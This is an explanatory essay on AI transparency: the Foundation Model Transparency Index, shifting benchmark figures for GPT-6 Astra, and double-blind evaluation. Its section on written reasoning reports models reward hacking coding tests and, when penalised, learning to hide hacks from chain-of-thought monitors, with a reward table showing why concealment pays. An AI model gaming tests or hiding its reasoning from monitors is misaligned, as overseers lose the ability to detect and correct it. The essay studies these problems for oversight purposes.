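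The average score rose sharply and then fell back, but these changes may not reflect transparency alone, because the researchers changed their method both times. In 2024 they began asking companies for reports, and each company used its report to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This accounts for much of the 21-point rise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that greater transparency is feasible, which is fair, since the information did become public. However, all 14 companies had agreed to take part, so the conclusion may not apply to others.

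In 2025 the researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. A developer could previously earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for during post-training, so a company that published as much as before could lose points. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points. The others averaged 25, partly because the researchers had only published information to score them on.

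The launch paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said that the indicators would change with the industry. Keeping the old indicators would have made the averages easier to compare, but the index would not have covered newer topics such as synthetic training data.

Six companies appear in all three editions, so comparing their scores avoids the effect of changes in which companies are included. Their average rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, but individual scores moved in both directions. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23.

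The best evidence that transparency has declined is specific facts that companies stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed the same fact about its 2025 model, and stricter scoring criteria can't explain these omissions. Companies may still be telling regulators more than before. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure that isn't public. Such disclosure would not raise a company's score on an index of public information.

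### Disclosure, explanation and evidence of behaviour

If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest at home, that person might want to know how the company made the chatbot, why the chatbot gave this advice, or how often the current version misses an emergency. People use the word "transparency" for all three kinds of information, but a company can provide any one without the others.

The index scores companies on what they disclose. Some of its indicators concern a model's behaviour, but a company earns the point by publishing a result, whatever the result is. IBM reported safety scores for its Granite model that ranged from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better, but it would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2. The index also has an indicator for whether users can see the text a model writes before its answer, but not for whether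 that text gives the real reasons for the answer.

If a company disclosed everything, including its training data and weights, a reader could check whether a particular person's birthday appeared in the data and calculate the singleton rate. But the data alone would not show which wrong date the model would give, or whether post-training had taught it to abstain.

With the weights, the reader could run the model and compute the probability of each possible answer to a question. This is very useful, but it tests the model on only one question, and the reader would have to repeat it for each new one. Nobody can yet work out everything a large network will say by inspecting its weights. DeepSeek publishes the weights of DeepSeek-V3, yet Kalai and colleagues found its letter-counting errors by asking it to count letters. In a finished product, the answer also depends on random sampling, standing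 instructions, stored memory and any web pages the system fetches.

Inside access doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected a different result, and cautioned that the finding might not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

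Disclosure still helps outsiders interpret evidence of how a model behaves. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers.

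### How a report goes out of date

The companies and researchers chose the models for the 2025 edition in May of that year and published the scores in December. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 among the models. By December 2026 all three companies had newer leading models. The scores remain a fair record of what the companies disclosed in 2025, but they don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

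A report can also describe the wrong version of a model on the day it appears. The safety scores that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, although that edition of the index scored Granite 3.3. Other reports come late. Kahn and Nolan write in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the report weeks after releasing the model.

Change logs should help with this problem, and all 13 companies earned the point for having one. But a company can earn the point even if its log is incomplete or late. OpenAI earned it, and later took 25 days to record that it had reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions, so customers may struggle to match an entry in the log to the model they are using.

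### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

Published test results can change even faster than models. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post on 3 September 2026, withdrew it soon afterwards and republished it that afternoon with different figures. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page. The table shows some of the results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

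| Result | 3 September, 2:23 pm | Around 5:20 pm | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

For a while, the page showed Astra hallucinating half as often as the first version had, and leading Anthropic's model in mathematics by almost 20 points instead of 10. Other changes went the opposite way. Two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark rose by nearly two points each. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing this because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

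OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run. It said it had made corrections so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It did not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

If OpenAI's hallucination test had 300 questions, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would mean about six wrong answers instead of 13, which could easily be chance. With 3,000 questions, it would almost certainly not be. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, the technical document published with the model, omitted the number of questions. But the rates for both OpenAI models fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a switch between two ways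 of running the test than like chance.

Both hallucination rates could be correct for the conditions in which OpenAI measured them, so none of this shows that OpenAI falsified a result. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual, because the checkpoint and the test settings often change in the last days before a launch. But a reader who saw only the 5:20 pm version could not have known there was another figure.

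### A model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer and can be useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, describes using GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more advanced model during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected the hacking much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The reasoning often included an explicit plan to get around the task.

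A developer who finds such a plan may be tempted to penalise it. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

- The frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
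- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned grew from about 11 to 46. A monitor that caught only the openly discussed hacks would have shown an apparent improvement, with the count falling from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a much larger apparent improvement.

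Another possible explanation is that the model became practised at these shortcuts and no longer needed to write about them. Google has some evidence against this. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. But the runs were small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large model.

The penalty can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time, while a shortcut, such as code that recognises the tests, passes 90% of the time. The model earns one point for passing and loses 0.6 points if its reasoning mentions the shortcut.

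| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than a shortcut the model discusses openly, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns the most. Reinforcement learning will therefore train the model not to mention its shortcuts. The penalty could work if the model had to write about a shortcut in order to carry it out. For example, if staying silent cut the shortcut's success rate to 30%, the honest attempt would earn more. Some complicated shortcuts may require written planning, but a model can take a simple one without it.

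*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar policy. The speaker's team rewarded only the outcome during reinforcement learning, because training on the reasoning risks teaching a model to trick whoever grades it. But the team had first fine-tuned the model on written examples, which the speaker concedes also puts some pressure on the reasoning.

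Leaving the reasoning alone preserves its value as evidence but doesn't make it complete. At the start of Google's run, the model left about one hack in nine unmentioned. Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

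### Records and tests that outsiders can check

Companies could fix part of the problem with little effort. Chen would like it to be an industry norm for companies to report what changed about the test when they revise a benchmark result. For Astra, a dated note beside each figure could have given the checkpoint, the reasoning level, the number of questions and the reason for the revision. Readers could then have learned that the hallucination rate had halved and then doubled without searching archived web pages.

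More disclosure isn't always more useful, though. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should first decide who a report is for and what decisions it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, but the point is sound. A security team can act on a description of a recent attack. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs error rates for the version it would use, and would learn little from the company's organisation chart, even though disclosing the chart earns a point in the index.

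Outside testers can supply figures that don't depend on the company's own account, but developers can train on any test questions the testers publish. Even private questions reach the company's servers when testers send them through its ordinary interface, so the testers have to trust the company not to use them. Testers could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but the company doesn't want to hand over its weights.

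Double-blind evaluation, which Google DeepMind piloted in August 2026, is a way round this. It hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. One method is confidential computing, in which a processor runs the test in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret parts. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these and other methods at a meeting in May, concentrating on how to make them work under real-world constraints.

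Readers also need to know who funds the testers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and that it had carried out no paid evaluations. Readers may still worry about the 32%, but they can take it into account when reading Transluce's results on Anthropic's models.

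The sealed hardware could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights it ran. If the company published the fingerprint of every version it deployed, customers could check whether a test result applied to the model they were using, without seeing the weights.
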